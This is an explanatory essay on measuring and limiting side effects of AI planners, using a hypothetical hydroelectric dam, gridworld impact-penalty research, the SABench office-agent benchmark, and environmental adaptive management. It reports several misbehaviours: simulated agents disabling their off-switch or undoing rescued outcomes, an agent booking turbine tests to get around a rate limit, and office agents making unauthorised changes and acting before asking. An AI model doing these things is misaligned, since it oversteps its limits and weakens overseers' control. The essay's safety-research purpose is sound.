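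*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives two reasons for hope. The world is already fairly well suited to people, so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good. Different machines also tend to cause similar side effects, so a general remedy might work for many tasks. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. The paper adds that the real concern is harm to others, so there is no need to prevent a side effect that everyone likes.

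### Paying for change

Most of these methods date from 2018 to 2022. They score the planner at each step as follows:

score = task reward − λ × d(actual state, baseline state)

Here d measures how far the world has moved from the baseline, and the weight λ (lambda) sets how heavily the planner is penalized for that change. A planner with an impact penalty can still cause a large change if the reward is large enough. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot that has to break eggs to make an omelette but can easily walk around a vase. A ban on all irreversible changes would prevent the robot from making the omelette.

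One simple measure is whether the planner could still return to the baseline state. Its flaw is that every irreversible action gets the maximum penalty, so a robot that has broken one vase can break 99 more for free. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability instead:

d(s, s′) = (1/N) × Σ max(R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0)

The actual state is s, the baseline state is s′, and the sum runs over all N possible states x. R(s, x) is 1 if the planner is already in state x, less if it needs many steps to get there, and 0 if it never can. Suppose there are ten states, all reachable from the baseline, and an action makes three of them permanently unreachable. If the number of steps doesn't matter, the penalty is 3/10.

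Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, count goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals. Q_i(s, a) is the reward it could expect on extra goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. With ∅ for doing nothing, the formulas are:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

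score(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

Suppose there are two extra goals, each worth 10 if the agent does nothing. If an action changes these values to 7 and 12, the penalty is 3 + 2 = 5, which is divided by the original total of 20 to give 0.25. Gains count as well as losses because an agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal. If only losses counted, it could do this without penalty.

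The extra goals can be random. In one test, five were enough to prevent the side effect. Turner and colleagues suggest that if an agent can still pursue many different goals, it can usually still pursue the one people really wanted.

Both measures track what the planner itself can still do, and a drowned angler does not affect how much water the dam planner can release tomorrow. Relative reachability would register the death only if the planner's model included anglers, and attainable utility would also need an extra goal that depended on them. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that such methods assume the agent represents the world well enough to calculate the deviation, but the dam planner's model does not include the river.

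### Three baselines and their bad incentives

The researchers tested these penalties in gridworlds, small maps on which a simulated agent moves from square to square. The choice of baseline mattered a great deal.

When the baseline is the starting state, meaning the world as it was when the agent began, the agent is also penalized for changes it did not cause, so it has a reason to prevent them. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer. Agents with either of the two penalties took the dish off the belt because eating the sushi is irreversible. A dam planner switched on in winter might similarly hold back the spring flood, even if fish needed it to spawn.

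The inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. With this baseline, the customer gets the sushi, but another problem appears in a second gridworld, where the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a lasting deviation from the baseline. Some agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which researchers call offsetting.

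With stepwise inaction, the agent compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. It receives a penalty only once for each change and has no reason to undo the change later. To include delayed effects, it simulates what would happen after the action and after doing nothing, assuming it takes no further action in either case.

Turner and colleagues compared versions of attainable utility preservation in five gridworlds:

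| Version | Crate stuck in a corner | Person bumped | Off-switch disabled | Rescued vase put back | Pallet kept from reaching a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Starting state | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inaction | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Stepwise inaction | No | No | No | No | No |
| Stepwise inaction, losses only | No | No | Yes | No | No |

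Stepwise inaction was the only baseline that avoided all five unwanted outcomes, and it did so only when gains counted too. However, the agents in the last four rows had a perfect model of their world, and an agent that learned without a model disabled its off-switch.

A year later, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) recommended against the stepwise baseline. In its example, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the vase would break if the agent did nothing, so the agent gets no credit for closing the door. A dam planner that opened a spillway gate would likewise receive one penalty for the predicted flood and then have no reason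 to close the gate.

"Avoiding Side Effects by Considering Future Tasks" returned to comparing the agent's effects with what would have happened if it had done nothing from the start, and replaced the penalty with a reward for staying able to do possible future tasks. Tasks that would have become impossible anyway do not count. The exact version avoided every side effect in four gridworlds but ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. On that puzzle, an approximate version caused about one side effect per attempt, compared with three for an agent without the reward.

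Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, distinguish desirable offsetting, such as closing the door, from undesirable offsetting, such as putting the vase back on the belt. They conclude that no existing baseline allows the first while preventing the second.

### Doing nothing at a dam

Inaction is a safe baseline for a cleaning robot but a poor one for anything that needs constant control. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a car on a motorway, which will probably crash if its driver does nothing. Almost any action looks harmless compared with a disaster like that.

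At the hypothetical dam, "doing nothing" could mean closing the turbines, which would dry out the river, or leaving them as they are. If the dam is releasing 500 m³/s and about 200 m³/s is flowing in, leaving the turbines as they are would drain the reservoir by about 26 million cubic metres a day.

A better default might be what the human operators would have done. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related proposal by Kosoy, in which the reference is the expected performance of an agent that always hands the decision to a person. The dam's owner could estimate this baseline from old release records.

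The inaction baseline is the same idea as the with-and-without comparison in environmental impact assessment and has the same weakness. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) points out that working out what would have happened otherwise requires a known causal model. Gridworld researchers have one because they built the world. If a river model wrongly predicts that a drought will kill the fish eggs anyway, neither the assessor nor the planner will count the eggs' deaths as an impact.

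Prediction is also harder for a planner with a general impact measure than for an assessor. The planner needs to predict everything in its model at every step, while the assessor predicts a few things that people have chosen, such as the number of fish.

Rahaman and colleagues do not use a baseline. They let an agent act at random and train a neural network to give each state a score that tends to rise over time. Broken vases accumulate because random actions rarely repair them, so states with more broken vases get higher scores. They then penalize the agent for any action that raises the score. The method needs a lot of random behaviour, which would be reckless at a real dam, and a random agent may never reach the situations that matter.

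### Charging the dam planner for changes

Suppose the owner gives the dam planner a fixed penalty for every m³/s by which the release changes from one hour to the next, added up over the day. This is a simple penalty with a stepwise baseline, where doing nothing means leaving the flow unchanged.

The full swing from 50 to 500 m³/s and back adds up to 900 m³/s of change. It earns $192,000 a day more than a steady release of 200 m³/s, so it is worthwhile if the charge is below $192,000 / 900, or about $213 per m³/s of change. Above that rate, the planner holds the release steady. A swing half as large earns half the extra revenue and incurs half the total charge, so it breaks even at the same rate.

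A gradual ramp does no better. Going from 50 to 500 adds up to 450 m³/s whether it takes one hour or nine. The best schedule under the operators' old limit rises only to 450, so its changes total 800 m³/s, but it also earns much less than the full swing. The table shows daily revenue after the charge:

| Charge per m³/s of change | Full swing | Best schedule at 50 m³/s an hour | Steady release |
|---|---|---|---|
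| $0 | $416,000 | $336,000 | $224,000 |
| $100 | $326,000 | $256,000 | $224,000 |
| $200 | $236,000 | $176,000 | $224,000 |
| $220 | $218,000 | $160,000 | $224,000 |
| $300 | $146,000 | $96,000 | $224,000 |

The planner doesn't choose the gradual schedule at any charge. An owner who started with a high charge and cautiously lowered it would see a perfectly steady river until, at $213, the planner switched to the most dangerous schedule available. Lindner and colleagues warn more generally that if a designer lowers the weight in fixed steps, the system might always jump from inaction to unsafe behaviour.

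A different baseline does not help. If the penalty applied to every m³/s above or below a steady 200 in each hour, the planner would still switch between the same two extremes at $40. If the owner measured only the reservoir's level at midnight, the full swing would incur no penalty, because every permitted schedule releases the same amount of water each day.

The problem is that the measure ignores speed. Lindner and colleagues give a similar example of a planner that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Increasing the weight of the penalty only brings the planner closer to shutting the plant down.

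The dam's owner could instead charge for the square of each hourly change in the release, so that a change of 450 m³/s costs 81 times as much as one of 50. At about $2.13 per squared unit, the planner's best schedule never changes the release by more than 50 m³/s in an hour. That schedule earns about $311,000 before the charge is subtracted, $25,000 less than under a plain limit of 50, because the charge also discourages smaller changes.

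An owner who knows enough to use a squared penalty already knows that speed matters, and could simply set a limit on it. A penalty is more useful where the harm grows gradually and there is no obvious place to set a limit, as with turbine wear.

### Beyond small grids

Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states. The learned dam planner has a million possible combinations of readings, which would give a trillion pairs even before fish or anglers were added to the state.

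Attainable utility is easier to scale up. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested it in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of coloured cells grow and die by themselves. The agent earned rewards for creating grey cells or removing red ones. The researchers also tracked damage to green cells, which did not affect the reward.

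With one extra goal, derived from random exploration, the agent caused 28 to 75 percent as much damage as an ordinary agent, depending on the task. In the most changeable of the four tasks, it caused 39 percent as much damage and earned 11 percent more reward. At high weights, it stopped moving.

A cruder penalty for any difference from the starting state protected the green cells about as well or better in the three tasks where the environment changed less. In the more changeable task, the agent with this penalty wandered and usually earned no reward. A river also changes, so good results for a simple penalty in a static test would be weak evidence that it would work for a dam.

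In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapt the attainable utility penalty to language-model agents and automatically adjust its weight based on observed losses. At the dam, such a system might raise the weight only after someone had been hurt.

### Learning from people's feedback

A planner can also learn which effects people dislike. In one method that Saisubramanian and colleagues describe, the agent learns a penalty from feedback on its side effects and their severity. It then looks for the least harmful plan among those that give up no more than a set amount of the task's reward, called the slack.

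If the dam's owner allowed a slack of 10 percent, the planner would have to earn at least $374,400 a day. It could do this while limiting hourly changes in flow to 100 m³/s, which would earn $376,000. The operators' limit of 50 m³/s would reduce earnings by 19 percent, more than the slack allows, so the planner would keep changing the flow at twice the old pace regardless of how many anglers complained. Saisubramanian and colleagues say the method is unsuitable for safety-critical effects because it puts the task first.

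Another method treats features of the world as locked when the agent is unsure whether it may change them. The agent looks for a plan that leaves them all alone and, if there is none, asks a person which ones it may change. The dam planner might ask whether it may change the river's level. The owner would say yes, since the operators did so every day, but would not specify how fast the level may change.

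Feedback can also be late or biased. If a biologist counts the young fish once a year, a planner that runs a new schedule each day will have run 365 between counts, and nobody will know which ones did the damage. Complaints from anglers are biased because those who have given up on the river don't send any.

People have limited time to give feedback. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes a robot that chooses where to ask for feedback and in what form, based on its estimate of how much it will learn. It asks for detailed feedback in a few situations and for feedback that takes less effort in others.

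Consulting the dam's operators would be most useful before the water moves. If the planner showed them ten proposed schedules, they would probably reject any with sudden jumps at once, even though they had never written the limit down. They would be less help with effects they had never seen, such as a slow decline in the insects on the riverbed.

Changing the surroundings is sometimes easier than changing the planner, an approach Saisubramanian and colleagues call environment shaping. The dam's owner could deepen the shallows so that they no longer drain at low flow, and the planner would not need data about the eggs.

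### How often office agents do more than they should

SABench, which *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduced in October, measures side effects directly. It consists of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers wrote down which changes the user had authorised. Collateral damage is any other change the agent makes, apart from trivial bookkeeping such as marking an answered email as read:

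collateral damage = changes made − changes authorised

In one task, the user asks the agent to answer a client's complaint. Four of the eleven models also added an unrequested comment to a linked support ticket. A program compares the agent's actions with the list, so no person or language model has to judge the result.

The eleven models caused collateral damage in 15.2 percent of 2,211 runs. Rates ranged from 5.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 percent for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although the two completed similar shares of the tasks. The rate was about twice as high when the records were linked to one another as when they stood alone or involved outsiders. Newer models had overtaken the leading models in the test, so today's rates may differ.

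Much of the damage came from ambiguous requests, such as "forward Alice's email" when there were two. The agents had instructions to ask in such cases, but in 38.8 percent of these runs they acted first. On clear requests, the rate was 8.4 percent.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* also reports that 12.8 percent of successful runs caused collateral damage. This figure is inflated because the ambiguous tasks had no goal and every run on them counted as a success. On the clear tasks, the share was 4.1 percent, or 60 of 1,477 successful runs.

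The benchmark records whether a change was authorised, and many unauthorised changes do little harm. People also disagree about which changes count. Three outside reviewers examined 106 possible changes and reached a clear majority on only 78. The majority agreed with the benchmark on 72 of those.

When three of the models were told to ask before writing to outsiders or to anything the user had not named, their collateral damage fell by 52 to 71 percent, but their task completion rates also fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. A dam's owner might face a similar trade-off with an agent that kept stopping to ask.

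In November, *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) applied a similar idea to coding agents that finish a harmless task but damage something along the way, for instance by deleting unrelated files. *Task Success Is Not Enough* warns against applying its office software rates to other domains, so they should not be carried over to power stations.

### Measuring the same thing in a river

The dam planner causes no collateral damage under SABench's definition, because the owner's written limits authorise every release. The language-model agent that booked turbine tests to get around the rate limit might count as causing collateral damage, but only if it did not have permission to book tests.

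A physical version of the benchmark would therefore need a list of permitted effects as well as permitted commands. It might specify how many centimetres the water may rise in an hour at a popular fishing spot, and how much of the spawning bed may dry out. Someone would also have to measure these effects, because no system automatically records the condition of a riverbank the way office software records every change.

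The evaluators would also need a baseline. SABench can replay an agent's actions on a copy of the original mailbox, and SafeLife can rerun the same world without the agent, but evaluators can't rerun a week on a real river. The owner could randomly assign each week to either the planner or the old operating pattern, with the river closed to anglers.

Measuring the effect on fish this way would take years. Suppose the number of stranded fish varies from week to week with a standard deviation of 50, and the planner adds 20 a week on average. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that increase at the usual 5 percent significance level, the owner would need about 98 weeks of each pattern, or almost four years in total. Damage that carries over from one week to the next, such as a weakened bank, would make the patterns even harder to compare.

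Testing planners on a simulated river with fish, banks and waders would be quicker. The simulator could score harm to them without including it in the planner's objective, as SafeLife does with its green cells. Different planners could then face the same droughts and price spikes. The simulator's builders would first need measurements of how a real river responds to fast changes, and the score would cover only the effects they had included.

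## Limiting and monitoring effects nobody foresaw

Hazard analyses, impact assessments and simulated rivers cover only the effects that people have included in them. The owner of the hypothetical dam can still guard against some unforeseen effects by keeping the planner close to conditions the river has already been through, watching the river for changes, and deciding in advance how to respond to them.

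### An operating envelope from old records

An operating envelope is the range of states and rates of change within which the owner lets a system run. The dam's written envelope sets a lowest flow, a highest flow and a daily average. The owner could use the release records to set a tighter one, without knowing why the operators ran the river as they did. Suppose the records show that, outside floods, the release never changed by more than 50 m³/s in an hour, and the highest and lowest flows of a day never differed by more than 150 m³/s.

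If the planner must stay within both limits, its best schedule holds the release at 150 m³/s for most of the day and reaches 300 m³/s by the second expensive hour. This schedule earns $280,000, compared with $336,000 under the hourly limit alone, and the release changes in 6 hours of the day instead of 16.

This envelope prevents any harm that requires flows or changes the river has not had before. It protects anglers, eggs and banks from such harm even if nobody thought of them. But it allows harm from familiar flows in an unfamiliar order. If the operators varied the release mainly in winter, a planner could vary it every day of the spawning season and stay inside the envelope. The owner could set separate limits for each season, but someone has to think of seasons, and with enough limits the planner would have to copy the operators and would earn no more than they did. The envelope also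 allows any damage the operators were already doing.

How well the limits work depends on how often the plant measures the flow. If it takes only one reading an hour, the release could rise by 200 m³/s and fall back between readings. The hourly limit should therefore apply to every 60-minute period, with a reading each minute.

Long periods of smooth running can also make people careless. *Adaptive Environmental Management*, from the research institute IIASA, quotes a 1978 warning that people and institutions can forget a limit exists if nothing ever surprises them. The dam's operators stayed far from their limit for years, which may be why nobody wrote it down.

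### Protection the planner cannot alter

The owner can enforce the envelope with a separate controller that measures the actual flow and that the planner cannot reprogram. This protects against unforeseen causes of a change in flow as well as its unforeseen effects. The controller would slow a sudden rise in flow whether it came from the power price, a software fault or a turbine test that an agent had booked. It would not limit changes in anything it does not measure, such as water temperature.

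The owner must also decide what the controller does when the flow reaches a limit. Shutting the turbines would protect an angler from rising water but drain the shallows, much as the device at Shell Moerdijk protected the flare but trapped gas in the reactor. It would be better to slow the change in flow to 50 m³/s an hour and return the dam to the operators' usual routine. The river would then take six hours to fall from 500 m³/s to 200 m³/s.

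A safeguard that has to act every day is much less dependable than one that acts rarely, as the arithmetic for the turbine trip showed. The planner should therefore have its own slightly stricter limit, say 45 m³/s an hour. The controller would then rarely act, and staff could investigate each time it did.

### Official guidance on AI in control systems

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* covers arrangements of this kind. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published it on 3 December 2025 with eight partner agencies from the United States and six other countries. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment.

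The agencies say people are responsible for safety. They advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, and they warn that problems can escalate before operators notice. Where AI does change the controls directly, they suggest having a person step in at certain points, for example when a second sensor gives an unexpected reading. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because the models can be unreliable and can invent plausible false information. Under this advice, a language-model agent at the dam could propose a schedule but not decide whether it was safe for anglers.

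The agencies also want every AI-enabled process to be able to switch back to conventional automation or manual control, and they tell owners to set the performance and safety thresholds that trigger the switch. They add that AI inevitably creates new ways for an installation to fail, so emergency procedures should cover how to bypass or replace the AI.

Another concern is drift, the loss of accuracy when a model receives data unlike its training data. New wind farms might move the dam's expensive hours to a different time of day, for instance, making the planner's forecasts worse. CISA recommends logging the model's inputs and outputs and setting safe operating bounds that reveal drift. The dam planner, however, produces surges from the first day, even with accurate forecasts, so an accuracy check would not detect the problem. A bound on the flow would stop the surges.

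If the dam's present operators had to approve each schedule, they would probably reject the first surge. But the agencies warn that relying on AI erodes manual skills. After ten years, the people checking the schedules might know only the planner's way of running the dam.

The guidance is voluntary and reports no trials of its advice. Its definition of safety mentions harm to people and property, with dams as an example, but not harm to wildlife, so a dam owner could follow all of the guidance and still strand fish.

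### Actions that nobody can undo

Owners can set stricter rules for irreversible actions, such as requiring two people to approve emptying a reservoir. These rules help when an action is obviously irreversible, even if nobody knows all its effects. They help less at the dam, where the planner can reverse any command within an hour but the effects are permanent.

The owner could instead limit how many suspect actions the planner can take before an inspection. For example, after 20 falls in flow faster than 50 m³/s per hour, the planner would have to stop until an engineer had surveyed the banks. This limits damage that builds up with repetition and that a survey can detect, but it cannot prevent damage from the first fall.

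Coal mining near Sydney shows why owners should not count on repairs. The Independent Expert Panel for Mining in the Catchment (2019), which advised the New South Wales government, found that mining directly under swamps can significantly change how water moves through them. It considered these changes very likely irreversible and saw little or no scope for repairing the fractured rock underneath. It recommended against relying on repairs for the most important streams and swamps.

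A change can also become permanent because people come to depend on it. IIASA's *Expect the Unexpected* (1979) describes the diversion of the Santee River into Charleston Harbor. The diversion created a stagnant pool of salt water that trapped silt and raised dredging costs. But it also generated electricity, so returning the river to its natural course became politically impractical. The dam's owner might find it just as hard to give up an extra $80,000 a day after receiving it for a few years.

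### Small steps and delayed effects

CISA advises owners to test AI first on test equipment, then on more realistic systems outside production, and only then in the working plant. Simulation can reveal dangerous combinations of known effects, but an effect missing from the simulator can only appear in the real plant. That is a good reason to introduce a planner gradually, as Yokogawa did at Fadhili.

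Suppose the dam's owner starts with an hourly limit of 50 m³/s and raises it by 25 m³/s each month. The owner would catch effects that appear within weeks and grow with the size of the change, such as stranded fish, while they were still small. The planner could make the full jump of 450 m³/s after 16 months.

Suppose that the banks start to slump 18 months after the hourly change first goes above 50. The first slump would come in month 19, when the planner had already been making the largest possible jumps for three months. If the owner waited 18 months after each step to see its result before taking the next, the 16 steps would take 24 years.

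Small steps can also miss sudden thresholds and rare events. A riverbank that holds at 400 m³/s may fail at 425 without warning at the earlier step. If the surges drown one angler every ten years, a one-month trial will almost certainly pass without a death.

The New South Wales government approves mining under Sydney's water catchment a few panels of coal at a time. The Independent Expert Panel for Mining in the Catchment endorsed this approach because some important impacts had differed greatly from predictions. Mining companies objected that it made long-term investment uncertain. Their complaint is reasonable, but approving the whole mine at once would give them certainty by exposing the swamps to more risk of unforeseen damage.

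### After every update

Leveson wrote in 2026 that accidents usually follow a change in a system or its surroundings, and that companies too often skip their procedures for reviewing changes. Before a new version of the dam planner goes into service, engineers could run it on a year of old prices and inflows and compare its releases with the envelope. This would take little time, and the hazard analysts would need to meet only if the new version did something unfamiliar.

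A replay catches new behaviour that shows up in the flow, but it misses familiar behaviour that has become more harmful, for instance because someone has opened a campsite below the dam. The owner therefore needs to review the analysis after changes on the river as well as in the software.

CISA recommends continuously refining models with new data, partly to make them more precise. At the dam, continuous updates would leave biologists too little time to measure any one version's slow effects, unless fixed limits kept every version within the same range of flows.

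### Treating the plan as an experiment

*Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (Holling, 1978) set out a way for environmental managers to act before they know all the effects of a plan. In this approach, now called adaptive management, they treat the plan as an experiment and change it as they learn. According to IIASA's summary of the book, an assessment cannot cover every conceivable result, because nobody can foresee even most of them. Managers should therefore plan for monitoring and remedies from the start and include their cost in the project.

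One of the institute's examples is the spraying of Canadian forests against the spruce budworm, an insect that kills conifers. The spraying saved the forests and many jobs, but over the years it left the trees more vulnerable to new outbreaks. By then people had few other options, all of them expensive.

Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013), in *Adaptive management of biological systems*, list six steps on which most descriptions of the method agree:

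1. Managers and the people affected agree on goals.
2. They specify several options, which can include doing nothing.
3. They build a model or design an experiment so that they can interpret the results.
4. They carry out one or more of the options.
5. They monitor the response.
6. They adjust the plan.

The third step distinguishes adaptive management from trial and error. At the dam, a biologist would predict how many fish would strand at hourly limits of 25 and 50 m³/s before the owner tried either. A result far from both predictions would reveal a gap in the biologist's understanding of the river, even if the number of dead fish was acceptable.

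Managers also need to decide beforehand which results will make them change the plan. *Decision-Making Triggers in Adaptive Management* defines a trigger as a commitment negotiated in advance about what to do and when, depending on what monitoring shows. For example, the dam's owner might promise to return to the operators' pattern the same day if the river at a fishing spot rises more than 20 centimetres in ten minutes.

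The promise does little good if people can move the threshold later. The pesticide plant at Bhopal had a high-temperature alarm on its tanks. Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, reports that when the company switched off the refrigeration, it also raised the alarm's temperature threshold, removing the chance of an early warning.

### How often thresholds lead to action

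Few projects carry out the whole method. Westgate and colleagues found 1,336 articles on adaptive management in the scientific literature, of which only 61 explicitly claimed to put it into practice. These described 54 projects, 13 of them supported by published monitoring data. The search covered only journal articles in English, so it would have missed projects that agencies ran well but never wrote up.

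Olszynski (2017), in *Assessing Adaptive Management in Alberta's Energy Resource Sector*, examined official files for 13 coal and oil sands projects whose developers had all proposed adaptive management. Almost all the steps of adaptive management were missing or incomplete. Developers proposed it for many more problems than their permits eventually required, and the permits that did require it were generally vague and seemingly unenforceable. None of the projects showed much evidence of learning. The sample is small and from one province, but about 90 percent of the projects then on Canada's federal assessment register mentioned adaptive management as a way to deal with harmful effects.

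Vague thresholds lead to disputes. At one of the Sydney mines, the conditions allowed only minor damage to streams, and people disagreed about whether the damage was minor. The Independent Expert Panel for Mining in the Catchment asked for quantifiable measures. Three years later, the Independent Expert Advisory Panel for Mining (2022) was still asking for numerical triggers for changes in swamp vegetation at another mine in the area.

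Setting a numerical trigger does not guarantee a response either. In the Padthaway area of South Australia, the groundwater plan sets triggers for water levels in observation wells. Six wells passed one of these triggers in 2024, but the plan requires the authorities to notify water users only when at least 20 do, according to the Limestone Coast Landscape Board's *Resource condition update for the Padthaway Prescribed Wells Area*. Requiring 20 wells prevents false alarms from a few odd readings, but it could also leave a local decline unanswered. At Glen Canyon, the Bureau of Reclamation had clear conditions for artificial floods and cold-water releases, but in several years it did not act when those conditions were met.

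Regulators sometimes step in before damage appears. The Conversation's *Australia's learning by doing approach to managing large mines* describes a coal mine in Queensland that could dry up the sacred Doongmabulla Springs. The mine's plan relied on adaptive management but said little about what the company would do if the springs were in danger. In 2023 the state rejected the company's new groundwater model as poor and banned underground mining until the company could show that it would stay within the approved impacts. The company challenged this in court. Acting before the springs failed matters because groundwater can respond so slowly that the damage is irreversible by the time it shows up in a well.

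American courts give agencies some reason to be specific. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Case Law Review of AM and NEPA* (2018) found that judges tended to uphold plans that spelled out the monitoring, the thresholds and the measures to follow. But a court's approval of a plan doesn't show whether anyone later acted on it. None of this evidence shows how often crossing a threshold led to action, so the dam's owner should have the flow controller respond automatically wherever possible and leave people only the responses that need judgement.

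### Watching the assumptions

Leveson proposes monitoring the assumptions behind a hazard analysis. An analyst who can't foresee a particular accident may still know what has to stay true for the analysis to hold. In this scheme, a leading indicator is a warning sign that one of these assumptions has failed or is weakening. For each indicator, analysts specify the assumption, how and when someone will check it, and what they will do if the assumption no longer holds.

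The scheme also includes signposts, which are foreseeable changes that call for a new analysis, such as nearby construction. Analysts rank assumptions by how severe the consequences would be if they failed. They ask only whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's life, without estimating the probability.

Collecting more data does not make up for choosing the wrong data. Before losing Columbia in 2003, NASA's Space Shuttle programme gathered 600 measurements every month, but according to Leveson, none helped to predict the accident. A later analysis of the programme's management used the length of safety reviews as one indicator, because engineers might start to work around the reviews if they took longer.

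In a trial at a drinking-water plant, a related method produced 43 warning signs, 37 of them new to the plant. Managers and staff thought 14 were important enough to adopt. The trial shows that experienced staff can learn something useful from the method, but it doesn't show that the 14 signs would have preceded an accident. BP partly funded Leveson's research, and Leveson acknowledges that the approach needs more careful evaluation.

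At the dam, the indicators might look like this:

| Assumption | Check | Response if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The release changes by at most 50 m³/s in any hour | Flow meter, every minute | The separate controller slows the change, and operators take over |
| The turbine trip has to act about once in a hundred years | Count of hot-bearing alarms and trips, monthly | Engineers redo the safety calculation |
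| The river model is accurate to about 10 centimetres | Predicted against measured levels, daily | The planner returns to smaller changes |
| Few people stand in the river below the dam | Fishing club and cameras, each spring | The owner reviews the limits and warnings |

The indicator in the second row could reveal the overheating bearing within a month, even if nobody had predicted that the planner would cause it. But an indicator can only monitor an assumption that someone has recorded. Nobody knew they were relying on the operators' habit, so an analyst working from the owner's documents would have left out the first row.

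### The surges and the insects

The dam already had the sensor it needed to catch the surges, a turbine flow meter that had recorded every release for years. The largest ordinary change it had recorded was 50 m³/s an hour, and the planner's first schedule included a jump of 450. If the owner had set 50 as the limit, a program could have rejected that schedule before any water moved, even if nobody knew about the anglers.

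A slow decline in the insects on the riverbed is much harder to detect. Suppose the daily swings in flow stay within the new envelope but still kill 5 percent of the original number of insects each year. The river model remains accurate, and no alarm sounds. A biologist who counted the insects every year would still have to distinguish the decline from ordinary variation between years.

If that variation has a standard deviation of 30 percent, the biologist would need about 16 annual counts for an 80 percent chance of detecting the trend at the usual significance level. By then, three-quarters of the insects would be gone. Comparing the river with a similar one nearby would remove the variation both share, such as the effect of cold spring weather. If this reduced the standard deviation to 10 percent, about nine counts would be enough, and the loss by then would be 40 percent.

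The Independent Expert Panel for Mining in the Catchment reported that, after decades of monitoring Sydney's swamps, nobody could yet clearly distinguish vegetation changes caused by mining from natural ones.

A general survey is more likely to detect an unforeseen effect, because its designers don't have to guess which species will suffer. *Adaptive Environmental Monitoring for Canada's Oil Sands* (Somers et al., 2024) proposes regular surveillance that compares conditions with expectations and flags any departure beyond a baseline or forecast threshold. At the dam, this might mean photographing the banks and sampling all the life on the riverbed each year, starting several years before the planner begins operating.

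The survey also needs continued funding. *Distilling and applying criteria for best practice EIA follow-up*, by Pinto, Morrison-Saunders and colleagues, draws on international principles that call for monitoring throughout a project's life. If the dam's owner stopped the counts after five seemingly uneventful years, the insects would already have declined by a quarter, probably without anyone knowing.
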